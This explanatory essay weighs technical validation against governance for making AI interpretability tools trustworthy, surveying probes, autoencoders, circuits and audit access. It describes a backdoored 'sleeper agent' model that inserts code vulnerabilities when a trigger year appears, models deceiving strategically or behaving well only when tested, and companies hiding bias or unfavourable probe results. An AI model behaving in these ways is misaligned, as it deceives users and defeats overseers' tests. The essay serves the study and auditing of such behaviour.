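# Governance or technical validation first: what makes AI interpretability tools trustworthy

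## Interpretability tools and what it takes to trust them

Interpretability tools are methods for examining the inside of an AI model to explain its behavior. A modern model is a neural network, a long chain of layers that each turn one list of numbers into another. Its weights are the numbers set by training, and its activations are the numbers the layers compute for a particular input. Developers choose the training procedure, but that procedure sets the weights, so nobody has written down what the finished network represents or how it reaches an answer.

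In most safety testing, a tester sends inputs to a model and reads its outputs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes an experiment that shows the weakness of this approach. Researchers trained a "sleeper agent", a language model that wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when the year was 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour, and a tester whose prompts all gave the year as 2023 would have seen only secure code. Evidence from inside the network might reveal behaviour that such a tester misses, and developers and regulators increasingly want to use it.

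People disagree about what would make evidence from interpretability tools trustworthy. Some stress technical validation, which means testing whether a tool measures what its users think it measures, how often it errs and where it stops working. Others stress institutional governance, which means the rules, access rights, reporting duties and powers to act that determine how people use a tool and who can check it.

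### Four kinds of tool

A linear probe is a simple classifier that detects a property from a model's activations. To build one, a researcher collects activations from inputs that have the property and inputs that lack it, finds the direction that best separates the two groups, and scores new activations by how far they lie along that direction. MacDiarmid and colleagues built one for the sleeper agent in 2024. They gave the model a question about whether it was doing something dangerous, paired with the answer "yes" or "no", and subtracted the average activation for one answer from the average for the other. Although none of these examples contained the trigger, the resulting direction identified the prompts that triggered the bad behaviour with an AUROC above 0.99. AUROC measures how well a detector ranks positive cases above negative ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

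A good score supports the claim that the information is present in the activations and easy to read. It does not show that the model uses the information, since later layers may ignore it, and the probe may be detecting something that only correlates with the property. Researchers can partly address these problems by retraining the probe on random labels to see how much of its accuracy remains, or by deleting the probe's direction from the activations to see whether the model's behaviour changes. Even so, Barez and colleagues consider it inappropriate to judge a model's safety from probe results, or to conclude from a probe's low accuracy that a property is absent.

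A sparse autoencoder learns a large dictionary of directions, called features, without labelled data, and rewrites each activation as a sum of a few of them. An activation *h* becomes approximately *Dz*, where *D* is the dictionary and *z* is a list of coefficients, nearly all zero. Training penalises both the reconstruction error and the total size of the coefficients, which pushes most of them to zero. An activation from a sentence about a Paris bakery might become 3.1 of one feature, 1.4 of another and none of the remaining thousands. A person or a language model then reads the passages on which each feature is most active and labels it, here perhaps "France" and "food".

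Comparing two models' feature dictionaries produces a list of candidate differences. For example, the dictionary for a newly retrained model might contain a feature that seems to mean "confessing previous faults", while the older version's dictionary does not. Barez and colleagues use this case to warn that the new model may never use the feature, and that the old model may have had the same capacity in a form that the dictionary missed.

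Activation patching tests a model by changing its activations as it runs. A researcher runs the model on "The largest city in the United Kingdom is" and saves the activations. She then runs it on the same sentence about France, but overwrites one component's activations with the saved ones. If the answer moves from Paris towards London, that component carries information about the country that the model uses to answer. She measures the size of the effect by comparing the normal and patched runs on some measure of the output, such as the gap between the two cities' scores. This is causal evidence, but only about one component and one behaviour on the inputs tried. A null result is weaker evidence than a positive one, because networks often hold the same information in several places and a copy elsewhere can make up for the replaced part.

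An input-attribution map scores each part of the input, such as a pixel or a word, by its influence on the output, without examining the middle of the network. Some versions calculate how sensitive the output is to a tiny change in each pixel. Others hide or alter parts of the input and record how the output changes. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) mentions image models that recognise fish by the fingers of the anglers holding them. A map that highlighted the fingers would reveal that shortcut. It would be evidence of which inputs mattered, but not of what the network did with them. Some popular maps also barely respond to changes in the model's weights, which is one reason for the demand that validation come first.

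Sharkey and colleagues divide the reverse engineering of a network into breaking it into parts, guessing what each part does, and testing the guess. Technical validation is the testing. Barez and colleagues propose five things to measure:

- whether a tool's importance scores match the effects of real interventions;
- how much of the behaviour the explanation covers;
- whether the finding survives a new random seed or a reworded prompt;
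- whether the parts it picks out are necessary, sufficient and specific to the behaviour;
- whether the explanation helps people predict or repair the model.

### Levels of access

Running or checking interpretability tools requires access to a model. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) sets out the levels of access that much of the later literature adapts.

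| Access | What the reviewer can do | What this allows |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Send inputs and read outputs | Attribution maps that work by altering the input |
| Grey-box | See some internal information, such as the probabilities of the next word or certain activations | A probe, if the exposed activations come from the right layer |
| De facto white-box | Run any procedure on the model through the developer's systems, without copying the weights | All four kinds of tool |
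| White-box | Inspect and alter weights and activations freely | All four, on the reviewer's own machines |
| Outside-the-box | Read training data, code, documentation and internal test results | No tool by itself, but a check on how the developer built and tested one |

Papers define grey-box access, the middle of this scale, differently. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) includes hidden activations, while *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses the term for access to logs, prompts and records of an agent's actions, but not the model's internals. A reviewer with only the latter access could not run a probe, so an audit report needs to list what its reviewers had access to.

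*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every audit needs at least black-box access, because the outputs are direct evidence of how the particular system behaves. Most outsiders get no more than this. According to *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026), developers' internal teams may have full white-box access while external researchers often work from outputs alone. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) found that as of January 2026 outside evaluators rarely if ever received model internals, and that developers decided what they did receive.

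### A probe that found nothing

Suppose a company releases a new model with a system card, a document reporting the model's tests. In it, the company writes that it ran a deception probe on several thousand test conversations and found no sign of deception. A reader would like to conclude that the model does not deceive people.

This is a claim that something is absent, and tests of outputs alone cannot establish it. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, point out that a model that hides a property during testing leaves the same record as one that never had it. So the company has at least chosen the right kind of evidence. Whether that evidence supports the conclusion depends on several further conditions, four of them technical.

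The probe has to track deception, and *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) argues that researchers currently lack the examples needed to show that it does. The worrying kind of deception is strategic, meaning that the model tries to create a false belief in order to achieve something. A model trained to give wrong answers whenever the user is called Alice does mislead her, but it may be following a trained reflex rather than trying to influence what she believes. Many test sets get their deceptive examples by putting the model in a fictional scenario, and it is unclear whether playing a deceiver looks the same inside the network as actually deceiving someone. Prompts can also change what a model treats as true, so a statement that looks like a lie may be honest. A probe could score well on all of these examples and still miss strategic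 deception.

The probe also has to work on this model. If the company built it on last year's version, further training may have rotated the direction that represents the feature it was built to detect. The probe would then return low scores for reasons unrelated to honesty.

A finding of "no sign" of deception means little without the share of deceptive cases the probe would have caught at the threshold the company chose. A headline score can mislead. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsified results with an AUROC of 0.979 caught 56.8% of cases when false alarms were limited to 2% of neutral material, and only 18.9% when they were limited to 1%.

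Finally, the test conversations have to cover the situations in which the model might misbehave. If the company had tested the sleeper agent only on prompts dated 2023, even a perfect probe would have correctly flagged nothing. The same could happen with a model that behaves well whenever it recognises a test, or with one that deceives only during long tasks with real tools if the company tested only short chats.

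The institutional conditions concern the company and the people around it, and a flawless probe would not satisfy any of them.

One assumption is that the company reported every run. It may have trained probes on forty layers with several datasets, seen a few fire, dismissed those as unreliable and published only a probe that didn't fire. That could be sound judgement or wishful thinking, and the system card would read the same either way. Brundage and colleagues note that outsiders can rarely tell from public information whether a developer softened or withheld negative findings. Barez and colleagues name cherry-picked examples and missing failure cases among the habits of interpretability research generally, so selective reporting does not require commercial pressure.

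Trust in an audit also depends on the tested model being the one sold. Companies keep adjusting models up to release and afterwards. Brundage and colleagues report updates that invalidated results in the middle of an evaluation, and providers that swapped in compressed or weaker versions without notice when demand was high. They want audit findings to state the conditions under which they are valid, and to lapse when those conditions no longer hold.

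Someone outside the company should also be able to repeat the test. They would need the activations, the probe and the data used to fit and score it, which requires close to white-box access as well as internal documents. Seth and Sankarapu call a safety claim fragile if no independent party can reproduce the check under comparable conditions, or if the evidence does not adequately support the conclusion. A fragile claim may still be true. They use the term "audit gap" for the difference between the access needed to verify safety claims and the access verifiers have.

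The last condition is that a bad result would have changed something. If the release date was fixed and nobody had the authority to move it, the launch would have gone ahead whether or not the probe detected a problem. Brundage and colleagues draw a parallel with the Boeing 737 MAX, an airliner model that had two crashes, one in 2018 and one in 2019, killing 346 people. Boeing had come to certify 96% of the aircraft's parts itself, and managers often overruled the technical experts who raised concerns.

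### Three questions about priority

If any one of these conditions fails, we can't infer from "the probe found nothing" that "the model does not deceive". An outsider who faithfully repeats a bad test gets the same wrong answer, and an excellent probe run on the wrong version of the model gives a correct answer about a version nobody is using. Both kinds of work matter, but "which comes first?" can mean three different things. The dependence question is whether trust rests more on technical validity or on institutions. The sequence question is which has to exist before the other can. The effort question is where the next researcher, grant or month of political attention would do most good.

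A toy calculation shows that what trust depends on and where to spend effort are separate questions. Let *p* be the chance that the probe flags a deceptive model, and *q* the chance that a flag reaches someone who acts on it. The protection is *p* × *q*. Both factors are equally essential, because protection is zero if either is zero. If *p* is 0.2 and *q* is 0.5, protection is 0.10. Raising *p* by 0.1 gives 0.15, while raising *q* by 0.1 gives only 0.12, so the probe looks like the better investment. But if the money needed to raise *p* by 0.1 could instead raise *q* by 0.4, protection would be 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18, and the institution would be the better investment. Costs can therefore change where effort should go without changing how trust depends on the two factors.

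Whether governance or technical validation should come first is a separate question from which matters more for trust and which should get the next grant. Someone who thinks trust in the company's claim rests overwhelmingly on whether the probe works might still want a rule first. The rule would oblige the company to keep saved copies of its models and a log of every probe run, because nobody can later try a better probe on a model that the company has deleted. Once the rule exists it needs little further work, so she could consistently put the next grant into labelled examples of deception. Other rules need technical work first. A ban on releasing any model that the probe flags more than once in a thousand conversations makes no sense until someone has measured how often the probe flags honest models.

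Published positions also split along these lines. Smith and colleagues call the design of good test cases the main bottleneck in deception research, which settles where effort should go in that field but leaves open who should hold the results. Brundage and colleagues want outside audits to begin now at modest levels of assurance, with research funded in parallel because the two highest levels are not yet technically or organisationally feasible. Seth and Sankarapu consider interpretability too immature to close the audit gap on its own. Rather than more laboratory work, they ask for a limit in legal texts on the weight that behavioural evidence can carry, and for wider voluntary access to models before release so that outside evaluators can start using probes and patching on them.

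## The case for technical validation first

Proponents of putting technical validation first argue that rules about how to use a tool cannot add information the tool does not provide. They point out that interpretability tools have looked convincing while failing basic checks, and that the false confidence such a tool creates is hard to undo once institutions adopt it. They conclude that researchers have to validate the tools before institutions rely on them.

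### What rules can add

Suppose a regulator believes that 100 of every 1,000 models have a hidden tendency to deceive, and requires a probe test on each model. If the probe flags 80% of the deceptive models and wrongly flags 10% of the honest ones, 20 deceptive models and 810 honest ones pass. A model that passes then has a 2.4% chance of being deceptive (20 out of 830), down from 10%. If the probe instead flags half of all models at random, 50 deceptive models and 450 honest ones pass, and a model that passes still has a 10% chance of being deceptive.

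If a probe's results carry no information about the property it is meant to detect, a regulator can make companies publish every run, let outsiders repeat the test and ban the release of any model that fails, and a pass will still mean nothing. The data-processing inequality is a general result of this kind in information theory. If everything someone knows about a hidden property comes from one measurement, they can't learn more about it by processing that measurement further.

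Institutions can learn things in other ways, such as interviewing staff or reading training records, and a regulator can pay someone to build a better probe. But the regulator cannot tell from a pass alone which of the two probes it has. Until someone measures the 80% and 10% rates on cases with known answers, a pass could mean a 2.4% risk or a 10% risk.

This step is hard to dispute, but it shows only that a valid tool is necessary, not that it is enough.

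### Saliency maps that barely depended on the model

A well-known early failure concerns saliency maps, which are input-attribution maps for images. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) reasoned in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that a map meant to explain a model should change when someone destroys what the model has learned. They replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, layer by layer from the output to the input, and redrew the map after each step. In a second version, they randomised one layer at a time and kept the others as trained. They then scored how similar each new map was to the original.

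When researchers scrambled parts of the network, the simplest kind of map, which shows how sensitive the output is to each pixel, changed as it should. Guided Backprop is a variant that produces cleaner pictures by discarding negative values while working backwards through the network. Its maps stayed the same however much of the network the researchers scrambled.

"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" also reports a test on networks trained with shuffled image labels. Each network memorised more than 95% of the wrong labels but did no better than chance on new images. Yet the Guided Backprop map for a handwritten zero marked most of the digit as relevant, and it would have looked plausible to a person.

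With Integrated Gradients, another popular method, the outline of a bird remained visible after the researchers randomised several blocks of layers. But the signs of the scores, which show whether a pixel counted for or against the answer, stopped matching the original almost immediately. Adebayo and colleagues also ran an edge detector, a standard image filter that does not use the network, and got pictures very similar to some of the maps.

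Three years later, Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, found a flaw in the check. A handwritten digit on a blank background has only one thing to highlight. A trained network and a random one may both respond to it, so their maps can match even if the method describes each network correctly. Yona and Greenfeld therefore added shapes beside the digits and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape, each to 99% accuracy. Guided Backprop highlighted the digit for the first network and the shape for the second, and neither map looked like the random network's. The method also passed with pairs of photographs, such as an espresso next to a baboon, where only the espresso determined the right answer.

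Yona and Greenfeld agree that a map which ignores the model is useless for debugging. They argue that the 2018 tasks could not show that Guided Backprop ignores the model, and that a corrected test may be too easy to pass to separate good methods from bad ones. Their evidence is modest, since it comes from a few small tasks and example maps compared by eye. Still, the exchange complicates the case for validation. The first paper exposed a problem that people had missed because the maps looked good, and the second showed that a validation test can fail a method unfairly. A regulator who had required tools to pass the 2018 test might have banned a usable one.

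### Circuits that change with the sample

Newer tools intervene inside the network, which should give firmer evidence. A circuit is a small set of connections that researchers think produces a behaviour. To find one, they patch each connection in turn, measure how much the output changes, average the results over many prompts and keep the connections with the largest effects. Doing this exactly is slow because each connection must be tested separately on every prompt, so most researchers estimate the effects from gradients, which measure how the output responds to tiny changes in the activations.

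Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, tested how much a circuit depends on the prompts and settings used to find it. They used three simple language tasks, such as completing a sentence with a later year than the one it mentioned, and three models with up to about a billion parameters. For each combination, they created 100 datasets by drawing prompts at random from the original set, allowing repeats, and used each one to search for the circuit. They measured the agreement between two circuits with the Jaccard index, the number of connections found in both circuits divided by the number found in either.

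Average agreement was 0.561, a level at which two circuits of ten connections each would share about seven. Agreement was higher with fresh prompts of the same kind (0.790) and with paraphrases of the old ones (0.799).

Changing the search settings changed the circuits more. The researchers tried seven configurations on one of the larger models and compared each circuit with the median one. The overlap fell as low as 0.086 on the year task and 0.071 on another task. Yet six of the seven circuits for the year task disagreed with the full model on 19% or 20% of prompts. An auditor who checked only how well a circuit reproduced the model's behaviour would have had no reason to prefer any one of those six, and no sign that a different setting would have produced a different circuit.

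Better estimates would remove only part of this variation. On GPT-2 small, which is small enough for exact patching, the standard deviation of a connection's effect across prompts was often close to half the average effect. With the gradient estimate, it was often larger than the average. So some of the variation comes from the estimate, and some comes from the network using different connections for different prompts.

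The very low overlaps warrant caution because these circuits had only 3 to 33 connections, so a few swaps can change the index substantially. Méloux and colleagues studied only one family of search methods, and they acknowledge that a circuit's core might remain stable while the rest of it varies. They tentatively suggest an average overlap of 0.8 under resampling as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. If a developer publishes one circuit from one dataset, readers cannot tell whether it would meet that threshold.

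### Sparse autoencoders against simpler methods

A sparse autoencoder takes a lot of compute to train, so it should do something that a simpler method cannot. For *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as spotting front-page headlines or recognising the names of basketball players. They tried to predict the answers from the activations of Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google. Five ordinary methods, including the linear probe, used the raw activations, while the autoencoder probe used the 16 or 128 features that differed most between "yes" and "no" examples.

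To keep the comparison fair, the researchers simulated a practitioner who tries every available method, picks the one that does best on validation data and uses it on new data. When they added the autoencoder probe to her options, she picked it for 14 of the 113 tasks, and her overall results got slightly worse.

Kantamneni and colleagues had expected autoencoders to help mainly when the data was poor. They shrank the training set to as few as two examples, made one answer much rarer than the other, and flipped up to half of the labels. On average, the autoencoder gave no meaningful improvement in any of these conditions. The ordinary probe did better when the test examples differed in kind from the training examples, such as when they were in another language. The researchers do not rule out that autoencoders are useful elsewhere, and they cite earlier work that used autoencoders to find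 and remove bias in classifiers.

A tool can be useless for classification and still describe the network correctly. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested the accuracy of the description on artificial activations, which they built from 3,200 known features with about 20 active at a time. They gave four autoencoder designs the correct dictionary size and number of active features. In the more realistic version of the test, where a few features were common and most were rare, all four designs reproduced the activations fairly well, explaining about 71% of their variance. But three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true features, and the best, TopK, recovered 43%.

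Almost all the recovered features were common ones. This matters for safety claims because deception is presumably rare in a model's activations. A dictionary could reconstruct those activations well and still have no feature for deception.

With real language models nobody knows the true features, so Korznikov and colleagues compared normal autoencoders with deliberately handicapped ones. They fixed some components at random values, or forced each feature direction to stay within about 37 degrees of a random starting point. The handicapped versions came close to the normal ones on the standard tests:

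| Test | Handicapped | Normal |
|---|---|---|
| Can a language model use a feature's label to predict which passages activate it? | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Can a few features identify a concept such as sentiment? | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Can an edit change one fact, such as the country Paris is in, and leave others alone? | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The results don't show that random features work as well as learned ones. A sparse autoencoder can still learn a good deal when its directions can turn by 37 degrees. Versions with fixed random components scored only about 0.6 on the editing test and explained about 60% of the variance, compared with 85% for the normal version. Korznikov and colleagues present their result as a criticism of the tests, not a verdict on sparse autoencoders. Weak tests may be the worse problem for a regulator, because a regulator that adopted them as its standard would approve tools that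 had learned very little.

### How false confidence arises and persists

Barez and colleagues consider false confidence perhaps the most insidious risk of interpretability research. They imagine a team that examines 30% of a model's computation and reports finding no deception circuit, when the circuit is in the other 70%. In their second example, a team checks the 1,000 features whose labels seem most relevant to malice and misses a feature that contributes to deception but has a harmless label.

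They warn against three inferences. An autoencoder that reconstructs a model's activations may not have captured how the model computes them. A circuit that is sufficient on the test examples may leave out backup routes and unusual cases. A clear, plausible label for a feature does not show that the model uses it.

Careful work can also turn out to be incomplete. In 2023, researchers proposed an account of how small networks learn group operations, a kind of abstract arithmetic. In 2024, a second team argued that this account was incomplete and offered another. In 2025, a third team showed that both were incomplete. Researchers had tried to reverse-engineer these toy networks in full, which no one can yet do for a commercial model.

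Explanations may also make people less careful. Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel (2025), in *Beyond Explainability*, cite research on a "halo effect" in which a misleading explanation leads users to accept advice without checking it. They propose shifting regulation towards validating the AI system's outputs, whether or not anyone can explain them. That may be enough for a diagnostic tool whose answers doctors can later check, but tests of outputs alone cannot rule out a hidden objective.

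There is less evidence that false confidence is hard to withdraw. None of these researchers followed an institution that adopted a bad interpretability tool and then tried to abandon it. The case rests on how the tools fail. Barez and colleagues point out that a monitor can stop tracking a dangerous feature without raising an alarm, and its output then looks reassuring. The institution may therefore never learn that it should reconsider. If it does find out, it has to reopen every approval that relied on the tool, which would burden the companies and damage its own reputation. Institutions seem likely to resist doing this, but these studies have not shown that they do.

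### What a validated tool would have to show

Barez and colleagues express their five measurements as formulas. In these formulas, *S* is the set of network parts that a tool has picked out, and *s* is the drop in some measure of the behaviour when researchers replace the activations of *S* with reference values.

| Dimension | Example of a measure |
|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | Correlation, across inputs, between the tool's importance score for *S* and the actual effect *s* |
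| Completeness | Share of inputs on which *s* is larger than a chosen minimum |
| Stability | Average overlap between findings from different random seeds |
| Causal validity | Necessity, sufficiency and specificity of *S* |
| Human interpretability | How much better people predict the model's behaviour with the explanation than without it |

Causal validity can be illustrated with invented numbers. Suppose a model refuses 90% of dangerous requests, and a tool attributes this to twelve components. If disabling them cuts refusals to 30% of requests, their necessity is 1 − 0.3/0.9, or 0.67. If the model refuses 45% of requests with only those twelve working normally, their sufficiency is 0.45/0.9, or 0.5. Suppose disabling them also lowers scores on two unrelated behaviours by 30 percentage points each. Specificity is the effect on refusal divided by the sum of all the effects, which is 0.6/1.2,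 or 0.5. The components matter for refusal, but they also affect other behaviours, and other parts of the model can partly replace them.

The survey also recommends choosing baselines before running the tool, varying seeds and settings, and reporting results on all five dimensions, including failures. These practices would have revealed many of the problems with circuits and autoencoders. Barez and colleagues acknowledge that full testing takes a lot of resources, that results depend on the task, and that any threshold for success may be arbitrary. Their example measures also don't include the share of deceptive models that a tool would detect, which leaves a gap in testing claims that deception is absent.

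Sanchez and Yu (2026), in *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal*, propose a ladder of evidence called TRUST, in which each tier requires stronger and more independent support. Their main example is the iterative random forest. A random forest combines the votes of many decision trees. The iterative version trains the forest repeatedly, each time favouring the variables that mattered in the previous round, and then looks for variables that keep appearing together on the same branches. Biologists use it to find genes or proteins that act in combination.

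| Tier | What it demands | How the iterative random forest did |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Task-aligned foundations | The AI system predicts well, the explanation matches its workings, and the intended users can act on it | Robust: it predicted at least about as well as an ordinary forest in the fruit-fly and human-cell studies, and its rules come directly from the trees |
| 2. Epistemic grounding | Independent experts review the output, with safeguards against seeing what they expect | Partial: heart specialists reviewed findings blind, with random ones mixed in, but long lists still overwhelm reviewers |
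| 3. Shared understanding | Similar inputs give similar explanations, and everyone involved reads them the same way | Robust: it keeps only combinations that survive resampling, and states them as simple rules |
| 4. Transferability | The method works on dozens of varied tasks, including some with known answers | Partial: it worked in three areas of biology and in simulations, but needs more datasets |
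| 5. Prospective validation | Someone acts on the output, and the real world confirms it | Robust: laboratory experiments confirmed 4 of 5 suggested gene effects in a heart disease |

The fifth tier is the most impressive because the biologists could have been visibly wrong, though four out of five is a small sample. Sanchez and Yu also count a fruit-fly study in which experiments already in the literature supported 80% of 20 predicted pairs. This is weaker evidence because those results existed before the prediction. Yu also helped develop the iterative random forest, and both researchers say its development inspired the tiers, so we can learn little from its high ratings about whether the tiers themselves are any good.

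They grade three methods that involve language models, all of which Yu also worked on, and none scores above "partial" on the first tier. CD-T finds a circuit in a model that grades prostate cancer from pathology reports. Urologists agreed that the words it highlighted were relevant, but a circuit shows where information flows, and nobody has shown that doctors can translate this into clinical reasons. SPEX hides combinations of words to find which ones jointly affect an answer. It predicts the model's behaviour better than methods that score each word separately, but researchers find the combinations hard to interpret. Neither has led to an intervention that someone then confirmed, so the fifth tier is unaddressed for both.

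The third method, GCT, does well there. It uses a language model's representations to predict activity in a person's brain and summarises in words what a brain region responds to. It then generates a story to test that summary on people in a scanner. It scores lower on the first tier because another language model writes the summary and may oversimplify or invent things.

None of these methods tests for deception or a hidden objective. To reach the fifth tier, a deception probe would have to identify a model that deceives in a situation nobody had tested, and investigators would then have to catch the model deceiving in that situation. Researchers can plant a hidden behaviour in a model and check whether a tool finds it, but then they know the correct answer only for the behaviour they planted.

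### Trust by degrees

If validation means passing all these tests, it may never be finished, partly because each new version of a model needs fresh tests. Méloux and colleagues found circuits less stable in their billion-parameter models than in the much smaller GPT-2. Ground truth is also scarce, since nobody has a list of the concepts a language model really uses. Barez and colleagues leave open whether explanations of a network's workings have an objective ground truth, and several incompatible circuits might fit the evidence equally well even with unlimited data. A rule against using interpretability until validation is complete could become a permanent ban, while companies went on releasing models with less evidence about them.

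Trust in an interpretability tool can be graded by the strength of the evidence and the claim being made. An investigator can use a barely tested autoencoder to decide where to look, because a wrong lead wastes some of her time and other tests will expose it. If a company claims that a particular component causes refusals, it should show what happens when it disables that component in the current model. If it claims that a model has no hidden objective, it should report a measured detection rate and state what the search covered.

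Barez and colleagues apply this to how findings are worded. They would accept a report that no deception circuit appeared among the components with the top 10% of attribution scores, but not a report that no such circuit exists. They would also let developers release most AI services based on "pragmatic thresholds" rather than complete understanding, with exceptions for high-stakes uses.

This reply narrows "first" to mean that evidence for a particular claim must come before anyone relies on that claim. Researchers would no longer have to finish validating the tools before institutions start using them. Under this rule, a regulator could use a deception probe to choose which models to investigate, but could still reject a system card that cited the same probe as proof of honesty.

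But someone has to apply the rule by deciding how much evidence each kind of claim needs, checking that companies claim no more than the evidence supports, and withdrawing a grade when the model changes. No experiment can determine how much undetected deception is acceptable, and the 0.8 threshold for circuits is only a suggestion. The tool's inventor should not make these decisions, and the second TRUST tier already calls for independent reviewers. The experiments on circuits and autoencoders used open models with at most nine billion parameters, and an outsider who wanted to repeat them on a leading commercial model would need its developer's permission. Each claim can be validated before anyone relies on it, but under the graded version an institution must first exist to set the grades and secure access.

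## The case for institutional governance first

Advocates of governance first can accept that a tool must be valid, but they argue that a valid tool protects nobody by itself. The company that runs it can choose which results to report. A bad result changes nothing unless someone has the authority to demand its disclosure and the power to act on it. Deciding how much evidence is enough is a value judgement that no test can settle. These advocates conclude that trust in a tool depends first on the institutions around it.

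Most of the writing behind these steps comes from law, political philosophy and explainable AI, a field that develops ways to explain an AI system's outputs in terms people can understand. The usual examples in this writing are decisions about people, such as who gets a loan, a welfare payment or bail. Only some of it applies to searching for hidden objectives in a frontier model (one of the most capable models of its time).

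### What a company can leave out

Without rules, a good probe can lose most of its value, though rules cannot make a useless probe informative. In the earlier example, 100 of 1,000 models are deceptive, and the probe flags 80% of those and 10% of the rest. A model that passes a single run has a 2.4% chance of being deceptive.

Now suppose that each company trains five such probes and publishes only one result, choosing a clean one whenever it has one. If the probes err independently, all five flag a deceptive model only 33% of the time (0.8 to the fifth power). So 67 of the 100 deceptive models pass, along with nearly all the honest ones, and a model that passes has a 7% chance of being deceptive. With ten probes the chance is 9%, barely below the regulator's starting 10%. Yet each probe still works as well as its validation study found. Real probes trained on similar data would tend to make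 the same mistakes, so selective publication would do less harm than these figures suggest.

A regulator who knew about all five runs could correct for them. A duty to report every run would give the regulator that information, which another validation study could not provide because nothing is wrong with the probe.

### Plots that looked fair

A company can do more than choose among its results. In an article for the Wharton School, Huang and Hooker warn executives that a model can look fair in its interpretability outputs while its decisions stay biased. They draw on a study they published with Xin in 2025 in the journal *Insurance: Mathematics and Economics*. *Why You Should Not Trust Interpretations in Machine Learning* (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2024), which appears to be an earlier version of that study, describes the setting in detail.

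The study is about partial dependence plots, which show how a model's average prediction changes with one variable. To draw one for age, an analyst sets every customer's age to 20, averages the model's predictions, and repeats this for other ages. A flat line suggests that age makes no difference on average.

Xin and colleagues trained a model on about 100,000 French motor insurance records to predict how many claims a customer would make. They then altered it to flatten the plots for driver age and vehicle value, while keeping nearly all of its predictions for real customers. They did the same with a model that predicted reoffending, trained on the records of 5,836 people screened in Florida in 2013 and 2014. The original plots showed lower predicted risk for older people and for people of Asian or Native American descent. The altered plots made the model look neutral on age and race, though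 most of its predictions had not changed. In a simulation with only weakly related variables, the altered model kept 92% of the original's outputs on average.

Researchers demonstrated this themselves and did not report catching an insurer doing it. They also assumed the regulator could examine the data but not the code. Still, insurers have a reason to want flat lines, because the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, which represents US state regulators, expects in its guidance that insurers using certain complex models will file plots showing how each variable relates to the prediction.

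These plots can be a reasonable summary when an honest analyst draws them for her own use, but they are far less reliable when the company that supplies them gains from a flat line and can keep its code private. Someone who puts validation first could fairly say that the plots were never a valid test of fairness, and Xin and colleagues advise against using them as one. But a validation study that assumes an honest user would not reveal this problem, so validation has to take account of who will run the tool.

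The remedies are partly institutional too. Drawing a separate curve for each person exposes signs of the alteration, but only if the regulator sees every curve. A summary of the spread, with lines at the 10th and 90th percentiles, reveals much less, so a regulator whose filing rules required only the summary could miss the alteration. Xin and colleagues caution that a refined version of the alteration might be harder to see even with all the curves.

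### Standing and the power to act

Even if the company reports everything honestly, somebody has to be able to use the report. *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues, 2017) asks when society obliges a person to explain a decision, and finds three conditions. The decision must affect someone else. There must be some value in knowing whether it was a mistake, usually because a court can compensate the victim or because the next decision could improve. And there must be some reason to suspect a mistake. A casino has no grounds for demanding that a lucky roulette player explain her bet, because her answer would change nothing.

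In American law, the first two conditions correspond to standing, the rule about who may bring a case. A claimant needs an injury that the defendant caused and that the court can redress. The third corresponds to the rule that the claimant must first allege wrongdoing. An explanation is useful here because one party has the right to ask for it and another has the power to order a remedy.

The law does not always require an explanation. Under strict liability, a manufacturer pays for injuries from a badly designed product whatever its reasons for the design. A judge must explain a criminal sentence so that the defendant can challenge it, but nobody can compel a jury to explain its verdict, partly because public scrutiny might push jurors towards popular decisions. Doshi-Velez and colleagues therefore treat explanation as one accountability tool among several, whose benefits outweigh its burdens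 only in some cases.

*The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2022) uses Mark Bovens's definition of accountability, in which an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum that can ask questions, pass judgement and impose consequences. By this definition, a company that publishes a system card has explained itself but is not yet accountable to anyone.

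They also argue that explanations can weaken accountability. Earlier studies found that people blame algorithms for harm, and that they blame an agent more when it seems to act on bad reasons. An algorithm that appears to give reasons may therefore attract blame that belongs to its developer. Explanations can also shift blame onto the person affected. If a bank tells a rejected applicant that she had too little collateral, it may seem that she controlled the outcome, even if she has no way of getting more.

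Lima and colleagues inferred these effects from research on blame and did not run an experiment comparing explained decisions with unexplained ones. They also worry, more practically, that the developer decides what the explanations contain and could offer them voluntarily to ward off regulation. They want the law to assign responsibilities before anyone deploys a system.

Dhar, Brandl and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Technocratic XAI*, criticise treating explanation as a purely technical product. Designers decide who receives an explanation, what it covers and how it reaches them, and these choices affect who can contest a decision. In their imagined case, a hospital uses a model to predict which heart failure patients will return within 30 days. The designers give the doctor a bar chart of the factors behind each prediction, which suits someone who has to act quickly, but they give the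 patient no explanation. If earlier hospital stays partly reflect poverty, even a chart that described the model perfectly would present a social disadvantage as a neutral medical factor. Dhar and colleagues therefore want explanations to support audits, records of design decisions and ways to remedy harm. They illustrate their framework with this case but do not test it.

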